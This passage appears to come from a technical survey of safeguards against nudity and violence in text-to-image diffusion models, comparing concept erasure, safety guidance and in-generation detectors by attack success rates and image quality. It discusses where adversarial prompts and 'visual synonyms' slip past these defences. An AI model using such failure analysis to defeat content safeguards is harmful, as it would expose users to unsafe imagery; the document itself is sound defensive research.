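Visual synonyms had a much lower attack success rate (ASR) against AdvUnlearn, which changes only the text encoder, than against most methods that change the denoising network. A filter that removes unsafe meaning has nothing to remove from a harmless phrase, but a retrained encoder can still map that phrase to different vectors, from which the network no longer draws a nude figure.

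AEGIS also had an advantage in the main comparison because it chose its heads using visual synonyms from the same source as the test prompts. Huang and colleagues therefore retrained three of the other methods with visual synonyms. The table shows the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | ASR, visual synonyms | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 17.00% | 28.80 | 77.37 |
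| AdvUnlearn with visual synonyms | 0.00% | 29.59 | 70.24 |
| ESD | 79.78% | 30.58 | 69.41 |
| ESD with visual synonyms | 0.00% | 29.56 | 70.45 |
| ConceptPrune | 11.24% | 30.63 | 72.25 |
| ConceptPrune with visual synonyms | 6.74% | 29.85 | 82.87 |
| AEGIS | 3.37% | 30.21 | 68.99 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that such training has a clear cost in image quality. That is true of ESD and ConceptPrune, but AdvUnlearn improved on all three measures. It ended with no unsafe pictures and only slightly worse quality than AEGIS. With 89 prompts, the difference between zero and three unsafe pictures isn't meaningful either. Much of AEGIS's advantage over AdvUnlearn therefore seems to come from having seen visual synonyms. (The corresponding figures for violence repeat some of the nudity figures, even across different methods, so they may contain copying errors.)

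Earlier experiments also favoured the text encoder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied the same training to different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then attacked the resulting models with UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack succeeded 64.79% of the time when they had trained the U-Net and 21.13% of the time when they had trained the text encoder, with almost the same FID. Training only the encoder's first layer was enough for artistic styles and objects, but nudity required many more layers, perhaps because people can express it in so many ways.

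Zhang, Chen and colleagues then connected the retrained encoder to other models. The attack success rate fell from 95.74% to 16.20% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 83.10% to 42.96% on Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% on DreamShaper, two models whose denoising networks differ more from the original. Because the encoder was the same each time, the differences suggest that an embedding can be harmless for one denoising network and unsafe for another, although the attack may have adapted to each model. The test used adversarial prompts, but the same problem would apply to visual synonyms.

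Retraining the encoder can also do damage that the usual quality measures miss. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used TIFA, a benchmark in which a model answers more than 25,000 questions about whether pictures match their prompts. AdvUnlearn had the lowest average ASR of the methods they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.4% compared with 67.6% for the undefended model. But its TIFA score was 63.1, down from 76.3, and its score on questions about the number of objects fell from 63.6 to 44.5.

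They traced the loss to the text embeddings of harmless prompts, which had moved closer together. They measured the spread of $B$ embeddings $z^{(i)}$ around their mean $\bar z$ as

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|z^{(i)} - \bar z\big\|_2^2$$

After AdvUnlearn, the spread of the prompt embeddings was only 72% of its original value. Prompts for two dogs and three dogs are easier to confuse when their embeddings are closer together. Yousaf and colleagues then developed SAGE, which also trains only the text encoder but penalises any loss of spread and any change in how similar harmless prompts are to one another. It had an average attack success rate of 1.2% and a TIFA score of 75.4, so training the encoder doesn't have to cause much damage.

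Yousaf and colleagues did not test SAGE on visual synonyms, which may be harder for it to handle than the prompts they did test. SAGE is designed to preserve the relations between harmless prompts, but a visual synonym is worded like a harmless prompt. Training SAGE to block visual synonyms therefore has to change how the model responds to some ordinary language.

### Do the selected heads carry the unsafe content?

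To check their choice of heads, Huang and colleagues applied the same steering to random ones. The ASR was between 0.00 and 0.01 on every set, no higher than with the selected heads. But steering random heads ruined the pictures, and NudeNet finds no nudity in a picture without a recognisable person. On everyday captions, the FID rose to 260.1 with the nudity settings and 548.7 with the violence settings, and the CLIP scores fell to 22.12 and 19.02.

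The test shows that AEGIS can push the selected heads hard without destroying harmless pictures, but not that these heads alone carry the unsafe content. The regression favours heads whose similarity to the reference is low for harmless prompts and high for unsafe ones, so their gates should mostly stay closed for harmless prompts. In a random head, harmless prompts may open the gate constantly, and each contribution then gets a push six times its own length. This difference alone could explain why only the random intervention ruined the pictures. A fairer comparison would reduce the strength for the random heads until the image quality matched.

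Park and colleagues used a better control, though only for harmless concepts. To rank the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by their relevance to each of 34 visual concepts, they generated 2,100 pictures and recorded which concept each head responded to most at every step. They then multiplied the heads' attention weights for the words in the prompt by −2, one head after another, starting with either the most or the least relevant. In one example, an object lost its copper appearance after they changed the 11 most relevant heads, but when they started with the least relevant, the copper remained visible until they had changed 71. CLIP scores for several other concepts showed the same pattern. Because the change to each head was the same in both orders, the result is good evidence that some cross-attention heads matter much more than others for a given concept.

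AEGIS doesn't establish this for cross-attention in particular, because Huang and colleagues deliberately treat self-attention and cross-attention heads alike. The regression's largest coefficients for visual synonyms were mostly in cross-attention layers, but the paper doesn't report results for steering only one type of head, so an unsafe image could depend on both types.

A high similarity in a cross-attention head doesn't prove that the unsafe content comes from the text, either. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt's value vectors stay the same throughout the run, and only the attention weights change as the image forms. If a visual synonym's contribution comes to resemble the reference in the middle of the run, this may be because the image has started to look like the unsafe concept, which increases the attention weights on the tokens that match it. Cross-attention would then be strengthening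 something that had already begun to develop in the latent.

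## Can an unsafe image be detected and corrected while it forms?

A partly formed image can show unsafe content that a text filter missed or that was not explicit in the prompt. A safeguard inside the denoising loop can push the image away from that content or stop the run. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues described in 2022 and published at a conference in 2023, established the first of these approaches. Most later methods change where, when or in which direction SLD pushes the image.

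### Pushing away from a fixed description

Ordinary guidance compares the noise predictions with and without the user's prompt $c_p$. SLD adds a third prediction, for a fixed text $c_s$ that lists unsafe concepts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detect-and-Guide*, give coefficients for the method that amount to

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - S\,M\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_s) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)\big]$$

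Here $s$ is the guidance scale, and $S$, which is at least 1, is the strength of the safety push. The mask $M$ is 1 for each number in the latent where $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_s)$ is below a threshold $\lambda$, and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose the network predicts 0.15 for one number without a prompt, 0.20 with the user's prompt and 0.22 with the unsafe text. Subtracting the unsafe-text prediction from the user-prompt prediction gives −0.02, which is below a threshold of 0.01, so the mask is 1. With $s = 10$ and $S = 1$, the result is 0.15 + 10 × (0.05 − 0.07) = −0.05, compared with 0.65 without the safety term. If the unsafe text gave 0.10 instead, the mask would be 0 and the result would be 0.65.

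The mask compares numbers and doesn't check whether anything unsafe is visible. For a harmless prompt, its condition will hold by chance in many places, so SLD changes an image that needed no correction. An early correction can also change the whole composition, so SLD starts only after several steps. But the text has most of its effect early in the run, so a long delay weakens the correction.

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. The table gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found, with four pictures generated per prompt. The FID compares pictures for 1,000 everyday captions with the undefended model's pictures.

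| Setting | Steps before the push | I2P, sexual | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 1,070 | 3,279 | 2,732 | 0 |
| SLD-Weak | 15 | 856 | 3,523 | 2,775 | 23.34 |
| SLD-Medium | 10 | 660 | 3,512 | 2,690 | 31.73 |
| SLD-Strong | 7 | 207 | 1,864 | 1,409 | 41.14 |

The weak and medium settings of SLD gave no useful protection against adversarial prompts but still altered harmless pictures. SLD-Strong removed about 81% of the detections on I2P but less than half on the two adversarial sets, and altered harmless pictures the most.

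### When unsafe directions conflict

SLD normally uses one text with 20 keywords covering seven categories, from hate to illegal activity. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer list gives broader protection. They ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5, another 2022 model, with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts, and changed only the keywords. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified as harmful, by NudeNet for the sexual prompts and by Q16 for the violent ones.

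| Keywords in the unsafe text | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Using only the sexual keywords almost eliminated nudity, but when the list covered all seven categories, nearly half of the pictures were harmful. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the categories' directions partly cancelling each other. For example, suppose the direction for nudity is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.2, 0.4), so subtracting it from a push towards nudity of (1, 0) reduces the nudity component by only a fifth. Subtracting the hate direction alone gives (1.6, −0.8), which makes the nudity stronger.

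The loss of protection also occurred with other keyword lists and on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where the harmful rate for sexual prompts was 7.8% with the matching keywords and 18.2% with all the keywords. It is less certain that cancellation explains the loss, because SLD encodes the keywords as one text, and the text encoder may represent each concept less clearly when the list is long. The loss also did not grow steadily with the number of categories. With a list of 42 more specific keywords, adding hate to sexual content raised the harmful rate from 2.8% to 28.2%, but using all seven categories gave 25.8%. The increase from mismatched keywords was also small, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the hate keywords left the rate almost unchanged.

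The remedy that Xiang and colleagues propose, CASG, makes a separate noise prediction for each category at every step. It compares the direction $g_i$ for category $i$ with the direction $g_p$ for the user's prompt:

$$g_i = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_i) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t), \qquad \cos\theta_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g_p}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

SLD then uses only the category with the highest cosine. If the prompt's direction in the example is (1, 0), the cosines are 1 for nudity and −0.6 for hate, so CASG selects nudity. The choice can change at each step as the image forms. CASG can also choose the unsafe subspace for SAFREE by finding the category whose removal leaves the least of the prompt's embedding. Neither version needs training.

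On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CASG lowered SLD's harmful rate from 12.7% to 10.2% on I2P and from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, a set of prompts originally written for video models. FID on everyday captions hardly changed, going from 52.11 to 52.00. CASG helped SAFREE less on T2VSafetyBench, lowering its harmful rate from 41.5% to 37.5%.

Part of CASG's large gain with SLD depends on how the keyword list is worded. Replacing the default keywords with synonyms lowered SLD's rate on T2VSafetyBench from 25.2% to 14.8%, and CASG then lowered it only to 10.6%. When GPT-4o chose one category per prompt before generation, the rate with the default keywords was 12.3%, not much higher than CASG's. But on another set, GPT-4o's choices gave 20.1%, compared with 15.7% for ordinary SLD and 9.8% for CASG. Choosing again at every step therefore seems useful for some prompts, but it slows generation. With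 seven categories, CASG raised SLD's time per image on an H100 GPU from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. It added only 0.08 seconds to SAFREE.

### Finding the unsafe region

CASG chooses a better direction but can't detect whether the image contains anything unsafe. Detect-and-Guide (DAG), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, detects this with an attention map. It computes the map from the features of the forming image and its own "guideline tokens", which don't appear in the user's prompt. In principle, the map can therefore respond to unsafe content regardless of the wording that produced it.

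The ordinary embedding of "nude person" makes a poor detector. Its map spread into the background and also highlighted a cat, perhaps because a cat wears no clothes. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted the embedding while leaving the model unchanged. They used five unsafe and three safe generated pictures, with masks that an automatic segmentation program drew around bare skin. The safe pictures had empty masks. At each image position, the loss has the form

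$$\ell = -\big[\,y\log a + (1-y)\log(1-a)\,\big]$$

where $a$ is the map's value and $y$ is 1 inside the unsafe region and 0 outside it. A value of 0.8 costs 0.22 on bare skin but 1.61 on the cat. The training covered all 50 denoising steps, so the tokens had to work on noisy images as well as clear ones. It used only the layers with grids of 16 or 32 positions a side, because the finest layers were too noisy.

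During generation, DAG leaves the first five steps alone and then combines the map with an existing form of safety guidance. It changes only positions where the map's value is at least 0.01. The strength of the push is

$$S = \frac{5A}{HW}\;T(a)$$

Here $A$ is the size of the connected region in which the map exceeds 0.5, $HW$ is the number of positions in the map, and $T(a)$ rises from 1 to 5 with the map's value. Where $T$ is 5, a region covering a tenth of the picture gets a strength of 2.5, and one covering two fifths gets 10. If the positions above 0.01 cover 80% or more of the map, DAG does nothing at that step, since such a diffuse map usually means no object has formed yet.

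The next table shows what the map adds on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SEGA is a form of guidance that acts only on the latent values that the unsafe concept affects most. The VQA Score uses a vision-language model to measure how well pictures match everyday captions, and the undefended model scores 0.70.

| Method | Fall in I2P detections | FID | VQA Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Strong | 81% | 41.14 | 0.64 |
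| SLD-Strong with DAG | 98% | 28.04 | 0.72 |
| SEGA | 86% | 33.47 | 0.70 |
| SEGA with DAG | 92% | 23.68 | 0.72 |
| SEGA with DAG, no adjustment for area | 97% | 38.62 | 0.68 |
| SEGA with DAG, no adjustment for the map's value | 54% | 15.94 | 0.73 |

With either kind of guidance, DAG removed more nudity and changed harmless pictures less. The gain comes from both the map's accuracy and the stronger push DAG allows inside the selected region. With an FID of 23.68, DAG still changed images from everyday captions about as much as SLD-Weak did. Li, Zhang and colleagues report neither a false-alarm rate nor the added time.

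The SEGA version of DAG did less well on adversarial prompts, where it reduced detections by 88% on Ring-A-Bell and 78% on MMA-Diffusion. AdvUnlearn removed over 99% of detections on both sets, though its VQA Score was only 0.54. Guidance can also fail when a prompt makes the model reproduce a memorised unsafe image, because the image can settle within the first five steps and later guidance has little effect on it.

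### Replacing the features inside a region

SafeCtrl, which Zhang and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (also from 2022), finds the region in a similar way but corrects it inside the cross-attention layers. A small added module compares the image features with learned tokens for unsafe concepts. It multiplies the resulting cross-attention map by a self-attention map, which spreads the risk to related parts of the image. The risk map $M_t$ can flicker between steps, so SafeCtrl smooths it:

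$$\bar M_t = 0.3\,\bar M_{t-1} + 0.7\,M_t$$

where $\bar M_{t-1}$ stands for the map from the previous denoising step. A second set of matrices turns the same text embedding into safer keys and values. The layer then mixes the ordinary output $Z$ with the safer output $Z'$ at each position:

$$Z_{\text{new}} = (1-\bar M_t)\,Z + \bar M_t\,Z'$$

If $Z$ is (3, 4), $Z'$ is (0, 4) and the risk is 0.8, the result is (0.6, 4). At a background position with a risk of 0.1, the result is (2.7, 4), so the background stays nearly the same.

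The detector learns from pictures with marked regions, and ten per concept were enough in the localisation tests. The safer matrices learn from pairs of unmarked pictures, one safe and one unsafe, through direct preference optimisation. This technique trains the model to denoise the safe picture better, and the unsafe one worse, than a frozen copy of the model does.

On I2P, NudeNet detections fell from 586 to 55, while the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.53 to 31.30. The comparison with other defences is less reliable because some baseline counts are identical to those Gaintseva and colleagues give for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and may come from that older model.

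SafeCtrl provides a more informative comparison by applying the same correction to either a region or the whole image. Correcting the whole image left 48 detections, compared with 55 for regional correction, but raised the FID on I2P pictures from 12.14 to 20.69. Regional correction therefore left seven more detections but preserved much more of the original pictures.

It is unknown how precisely SafeCtrl finds unsafe regions. Zhang and colleagues scored its maps on cars, faces and horses because no large collection of unsafe images has marked regions. These maps were poor early in the run and became accurate only in about the last fifth, so SafeCtrl acts mainly in the later steps. By then, withholding the text from Stable Diffusion 2.1 would change the image little. SafeCtrl can still work because it adds features trained to produce safe pictures, and these features may change clothing or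 surface detail even when the pose is fixed. Zhang and colleagues do not report the complete method's false-alarm rate or how much time it adds.

### Checking an estimate of the finished image

A safeguard can stop generation without being able to repair the image, but it has to detect unsafe content reliably before most of the computation is done. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by estimating the final latent partway through the run.

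They tested five recent models that use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. If $x_0$ is random noise, $x_1$ is the clean latent and $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1, the training path and the estimate are

$$x_\tau = \tau x_1 + (1-\tau)x_0, \qquad \hat x_1 = x_\tau + (1-\tau)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the network's prediction of $x_1 - x_0$. Take a number whose noise value is −1 and whose clean value is 2. At $\tau = 0.4$, it is 0.2. A perfect velocity prediction of 3 gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2, the correct final value, although the current latent is still mostly noise. Real predictions are less exact, but the estimates for one of the models showed recognisable scenes by the third or fourth of nine steps.

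The detector is an image classifier with 88.6 million parameters, adapted to take latents as input. Wang, Li and colleagues first trained it to imitate an ordinary image classifier on photographs compressed into latents. They then trained it on up to 50,000 labelled latents from the generator. The second stage takes a lot of computing time, because each example takes 5 to 28 seconds to generate and every generator needs its own detector.

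InGuard also acts before denoising. A small classifier reads the text embedding and blocks clearly unsafe prompts. For borderline prompts, a method called SAGE moves the embedding away from unsafe concepts, much as SAFREE does but with a gradual threshold. Among the flagged prompts that had originally produced unsafe pictures, SAGE made 29.9% to 67.6% of the pictures safe, depending on the model, which leaves the rest for the latent detector to catch.

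The table compares the complete system with an outer guardrail, which checks the prompt and then the finished picture. The test set has 10,000 prompts about pornography, gore, five protected cartoon characters and harmless subjects. "Safe" is the percentage of all requests that produced a safe picture or no picture. "Disturbed" is the percentage of harmless requests that the system blocked or noticeably altered.

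| Model | Latent check after | Safe, no defence | Safe, outer | Safe, InGuard | Disturbed, outer | Disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | step 4 of 9 | 50.97 | 98.18 | 98.23 | 9.93 | 2.63 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | step 5 of 10 | 47.66 | 98.76 | 98.78 | 10.63 | 4.52 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | step 5 of 10 | 44.26 | 97.90 | 97.90 | 9.33 | 3.51 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | step 5 of 10 | 56.72 | 97.02 | 98.59 | 10.05 | 2.81 |
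| InternVL-U | step 9 of 20 | 48.24 | 97.86 | 98.15 | 9.45 | 3.14 |

InGuard was about as safe as the outer guardrail and disturbed far fewer harmless requests. But the two systems used different rules for blocking prompts, so the improvement can't be credited to the latent check. Testing the detectors alone gives a better comparison. On Z-Image-Turbo, the latent detector found 95.59% of the risky cases with a disturbance rate of 9.40%, and a similar detector for finished pictures found 95.45% with a rate of 8.77%. This suggests that the estimate halfway through the run already contained almost all the information needed for classification.

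The complete system's low disturbance rates cover only cases in which both the prompt and the original picture were safe, which leaves out a large group of requests. The prompt classifier flagged between 34.88% and 46.77% of all requests whose original pictures were safe, mostly, it seems, because the prompts themselves counted as risky. Many of these users could have received an acceptable picture without intervention. The training and test prompts also came from the same procedure, so performance on differently worded requests may be worse.

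Stopping at the check saves 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps for a blocked request. Wang, Li and colleagues did not measure how long the extra checks take, and every image that passes still goes through all the steps.

### Reading the effect of the prompt

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that guidance already produces. Its method, CSTI, computes the features of one block in the middle of the network with and without the prompt, and subtracts the features without the prompt from those with it. For each feature channel, it records the average difference and the root mean square, which measures the size of the difference regardless of sign. If a channel differs by 3 at one position and −1 at another, the average is 1 and the root mean square is about 2.24.

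CSTI records these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, then makes one decision after step 15, using logistic regression on a compressed version of the numbers. Training a regression for a given model and concept takes 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones, with no adversarial prompts.

A separate set of $n$ harmless prompts determines how high a risk score must be before CSTI stops the run. For a new score $s$, CSTI calculates

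$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where $s_i$ are the scores of the harmless prompts, and it stops if $p$ is no greater than a chosen level. With 200 prompts and a level of 0.075, this happens when at most 14 of them score as high as the new request. If future harmless requests resemble those 200, the expected false-alarm rate is at most 7.5%.

To compare detectors fairly, Li, Wu and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag no more than 5% of 300 harmless test prompts. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts each detected, averaged over six prompt sets for nudity and two for violence, with the two concepts weighted equally. IGD classifies the predicted noise, and Wukong uses early features of the denoising network.

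| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 24.95 | 24.95 | 24.95 | 24.95 | 24.95 |
| DAG | 49.31 | 54.04 | 42.71 | 60.01 | 55.41 |
| Wukong | 84.18 | 86.88 | 80.03 | 77.56 | 76.19 |
| IGD | 90.80 | 87.05 | 83.81 | 75.92 | 79.76 |
| CSTI | 94.86 | 94.76 | 94.75 | 92.39 | 95.75 |

CSTI's lead was largest on the newer models. CSTI did worst on violent I2P prompts from real users, detecting 83.07% to 91.67% of them. DAG's low averages come partly from violence, for which Li, Zhang and colleagues had shown only example pictures. The test probably also disadvantages DAG, because CSTI is designed to stop a risky prompt even if the resulting picture would have been safe, whereas DAG checks for visible nudity.

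CSTI measures how the prompt changes the features, so it may detect the prompt's meaning before anything is visible in the picture. InGuard's latent detector evaluates an approximation of the picture, so it should be better at detecting unsafe pictures that come from harmless wording. Neither set of results includes a separate test on visual synonyms.

For requests that CSTI stopped, generation took over 60% less time on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The check should add little time to requests that pass, because its features come from calculations already done for guidance. But a model that runs without guidance would need an extra pass through the network at each of the three steps.

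### Selective or universal intervention?

SLD, CASG and DTVI apply their corrections to every prompt, so they alter harmless pictures too. CSTI leaves a picture exactly as it was unless it stops the run, but an unsafe image that it misses gets no protection at all. If a selective method misses a share $m$ of unsafe images and its correction fails on a share $f$ of the rest, the total left is

$$m + (1-m)\,f$$

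If a detector misses 5% of unsafe images and correction fails on 5% of those it catches, 9.75% remain unsafe. Even perfect correction would leave the 5% that were missed, so reducing the total further would require better detection. Correcting every image, without detection, leaves only the images on which correction fails, but an operator may have to use a weaker correction to keep harmless images acceptable.

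DAG and SafeCtrl fall between these extremes because they limit the correction to part of the image. AEGIS similarly limits it to certain attention heads, using a gate that opens when a head's contribution resembles an unsafe reference. SafeCtrl provides the most direct test of this compromise by comparing regional and whole-image correction, and regional correction was only slightly less safe. But that test used prompts from real users. Adversarial prompts may evade the detector more often, in which case limiting the correction could reduce safety much more.

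A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can stop more harmless requests than unsafe ones, because most requests to an ordinary service are probably harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, and the detector catches 95% of them. It stops 95 unsafe requests and 495 harmless ones, so about 84% of the requests it stops are harmless. Stopping them early also saves little computation. If each stopped request takes 60% less time, total computing time falls by only about 3.5%, and most of that saving comes from harmless requests the service should have completed.

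An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by correcting doubtful cases and stopping only the clear ones. The user then gets a slightly altered picture instead of none. InGuard handles prompts this way, but its latent detector can only stop the run. A detector would apply the same approach to the forming image if it triggered DAG's regional guidance at a moderate score and ended the run at a high one, provided the moderate score came early enough for the guidance to work.

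## Do these methods work in models that replace cross-attention with joint attention?

CASteer, UCE and many of the other defences above rely on two features of cross-attention: the text enters the image through dedicated layers, and the text vectors stay the same throughout the run. FLUX.1 and many other recent open models have neither feature. Adapted defences still reduce the number of unsafe images in FLUX.1. AEGIS is the only one with comparable results for both FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and it leaves far more unsafe images in FLUX.1.

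### How joint attention works

A joint-attention layer computes queries, keys and values for the image tokens (the image positions) and for the text tokens, then joins them into one sequence:

$$Q = [Q_{\text{img}};\, Q_{\text{txt}}], \qquad K = [K_{\text{img}};\, K_{\text{txt}}], \qquad V = [V_{\text{img}};\, V_{\text{txt}}]$$

The layer then applies the same attention formula as before. It compares each token's query with all the keys and gives the token a weighted average of all the values. It uses the results to update both the text and image vectors, so the next layer receives changed versions of both. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) points out that every cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion instead receives the same text embedding.

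The made-up example below shows the weights that one image position gives to two text tokens, to itself, and to a neighbouring position. The scores are the dot products divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

| Token | Score | Weight | Weight without "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0.134 | 0.212 |
| apple | 2 | 0.366 | – |
| Same image position | 2 | 0.366 | 0.576 |
| Neighbouring image position | 1 | 0.134 | 0.212 |

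When a filter removes "apple" in joint attention, nearly four fifths of that token's attention weight goes to the image tokens, whereas in cross-attention all of it would go to the remaining text tokens. Removing an unsafe token can therefore make the layer rely more on what the image already shows.

Joint attention mixes text and image in the output at each image position, so CASteer has no separate cross-attention output to correct. A defender could add up the text tokens' contributions alone, but after the first layer these also contain information from the image. UCE calculates new matrices from text vectors known in advance, but in later joint-attention layers the text vectors depend on the image and the denoising step.

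Joint attention also creates a new route for unsafe content. Even after a text-side intervention has cleaned the embedding, text tokens could pick up unsafe features from the partly generated image and pass them to other image positions. How often this happens is unknown.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, use joint attention. So do FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image, LongCat-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, which *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the open models of 2025. The designs vary. Yang, Li and colleagues explain in *SafeRoPE* that FLUX.1 has double-stream blocks, which use separate matrices for text and image, and single-stream blocks, which use the same matrices for both. The transformers PixArt-Alpha and SANA instead have separate cross-attention layers, and CASteer worked well on SANA.

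Safeguards that change the network's final prediction don't depend on the type of attention. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes one such method, DVE, for models that predict a velocity instead of noise. DVE compares the velocities for an unwanted concept and a safe alternative, and uses the difference as the direction for its correction. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) also changes the prediction, but it had little effect on nudity in the FLUX.1 tests by Huang and colleagues.

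### AEGIS on FLUX.1

AEGIS pushes selected attention heads away from an unsafe reference. Because the relevant heads might differ between models, Huang and colleagues repeated their search on FLUX.1-dev and again found a small group associated with unsafe content. The table compares the ASR for nudity with and without AEGIS.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4, no defence | Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS | FLUX.1-dev, no defence | FLUX.1-dev, AEGIS |
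|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 45% | 2% | 37.00% | 13.43% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73% | 1% | 39.00% | 7.46% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 9% | 86.32% | 47.76% |
| Visual synonyms | 98% | 3% | 85.39% | 39.70% |

On visual synonyms, AEGIS reduced the number of unsafe pictures to about 3% of the original number in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only to 46% in FLUX.1. FLUX.1's image quality hardly changed, with an FID of 67.56 with AEGIS and 67.49 without it, so a stronger correction might have removed more.

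The FLUX.1 figures are less precise than they look, because the samples were apparently small and differed between the undefended and defended tests. The undefended rates correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 100, 100, 95 and 89, while nearly all the defended rates for nudity correspond to whole numbers out of 67. On I2P, AEGIS seems to have left 9 unsafe pictures, compared with 11 for an ordinary negative prompt. However, the negative prompt did clearly worse on the other sets and raised the FID to 85.53.

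For violence, AEGIS lowered the ASR from 57.85% to 26.28% on visual synonyms and from 13.46% to 7.74% on I2P. Its reported drop on Ring-A-Bell, from 86.32% to 12.34%, is doubtful because the undefended figure is identical to the one for nudity and may be a copying error. DES, a text-side method, also appears to lower the Ring-A-Bell rate, to 38.72%, even though it didn't lower the rate on the other two violence sets.

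The results may be weaker because unsafe content is spread across more attention heads; models of this type have over 1,000, according to Yang and colleagues. Each head also mixes text and image, which could make its contribution harder to compare with a reference. A poor choice of settings could also explain the weaker results, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

### EraseAnything: training the text queries and keys

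EraseAnything, which Gao, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, adapts ESD to FLUX.1. As *FlowErase-RL* describes it, EraseAnything trains small LoRA adapters on the matrices that compute the text tokens' queries and keys in the double-stream blocks. The value matrices stay the same, so the adapters can change how much attention a text token receives and what it attends to, but not directly what it contributes.

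EraseAnything uses two losses to remove the concept. One is ESD's loss, with velocities in place of noise predictions. The other, the attention regulariser, penalises the attention weights at the position of the word that names the concept. During this part of the training, EraseAnything shuffles the prompt so that the adapters don't learn to suppress one fixed position.

Two further losses protect other content and extend the erasure to synonyms. One keeps the model's predictions accurate for a set of ordinary prompts. The other uses the attention features $F^{un}$ of the unwanted concept. It should move them away from those of a synonym, $F^{syn}$, and towards those of unrelated concepts, $F^{k_i}$. *FlowErase-RL* prints this loss as

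$$\log\frac{\sum_i \exp(F^{un}\cdot F^{k_i}/\tau)}{\exp(F^{un}\cdot F^{syn}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. Suppose there is one unrelated concept, $\tau$ is 1, and the dot products are 0.9 with the synonym and 0.1 with the unrelated concept. The loss is −0.8. Swapping the two dot products, which is the intended result, raises it to 0.8. Minimising the printed formula would therefore do the opposite of what the description calls for, so the fraction is probably upside down.

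The regulariser can miss visual synonyms, which contain no word that names the concept, and explicit prompts in which the meaning moves to other tokens. Huang and colleagues' results on FLUX.1-dev are consistent with this. EraseAnything lowered the ASR for nudity from 39.00% to 22.39% on MMA-Diffusion, but only from 85.39% to 80.60% on visual synonyms. It did not lower the ASR on I2P (37.00% before and 37.31% after). Yang and colleagues did find an improvement on I2P, from 10.3% to 7.5%, using a stricter definition of nudity and a higher detection threshold.

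### SafeRoPE: rotating queries and keys

SafeRoPE uses FLUX.1's rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between tokens. FLUX.1 gives every text token position zero because its text encoder already encodes word order. When Yang and colleagues changed these text positions at random, the model still depicted most harmless subjects, but it no longer faithfully depicted nudity, violence and some art styles. Random changes can also degrade images from complex harmless prompts, so SafeRoPE instead learns a separate rotation for each selected head.

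To prepare it, Yang and colleagues collected queries and keys that each head produced for unsafe subjects. Singular value decomposition then gives the main directions among these vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. With $P = UU^\top$, the risk score of a query $q$ is the share of its squared length that lies in the unsafe subspace:

$$\rho = \frac{\|Pq\|_2^2}{\|q\|_2^2}$$

They selected a head if the share of its vectors with a risk above 0.7 was at least 50 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. In those heads, SafeRoPE changes the query to

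$$\tilde q = U\exp(\rho A)\,U^\top q + (I-P)\,q$$

and treats the keys in the same way. The matrix $A$ is learned and has a form that makes $\exp(\rho A)$ a rotation. The higher the risk, the further the unsafe part of the vector turns. The rest of the vector stays the same.

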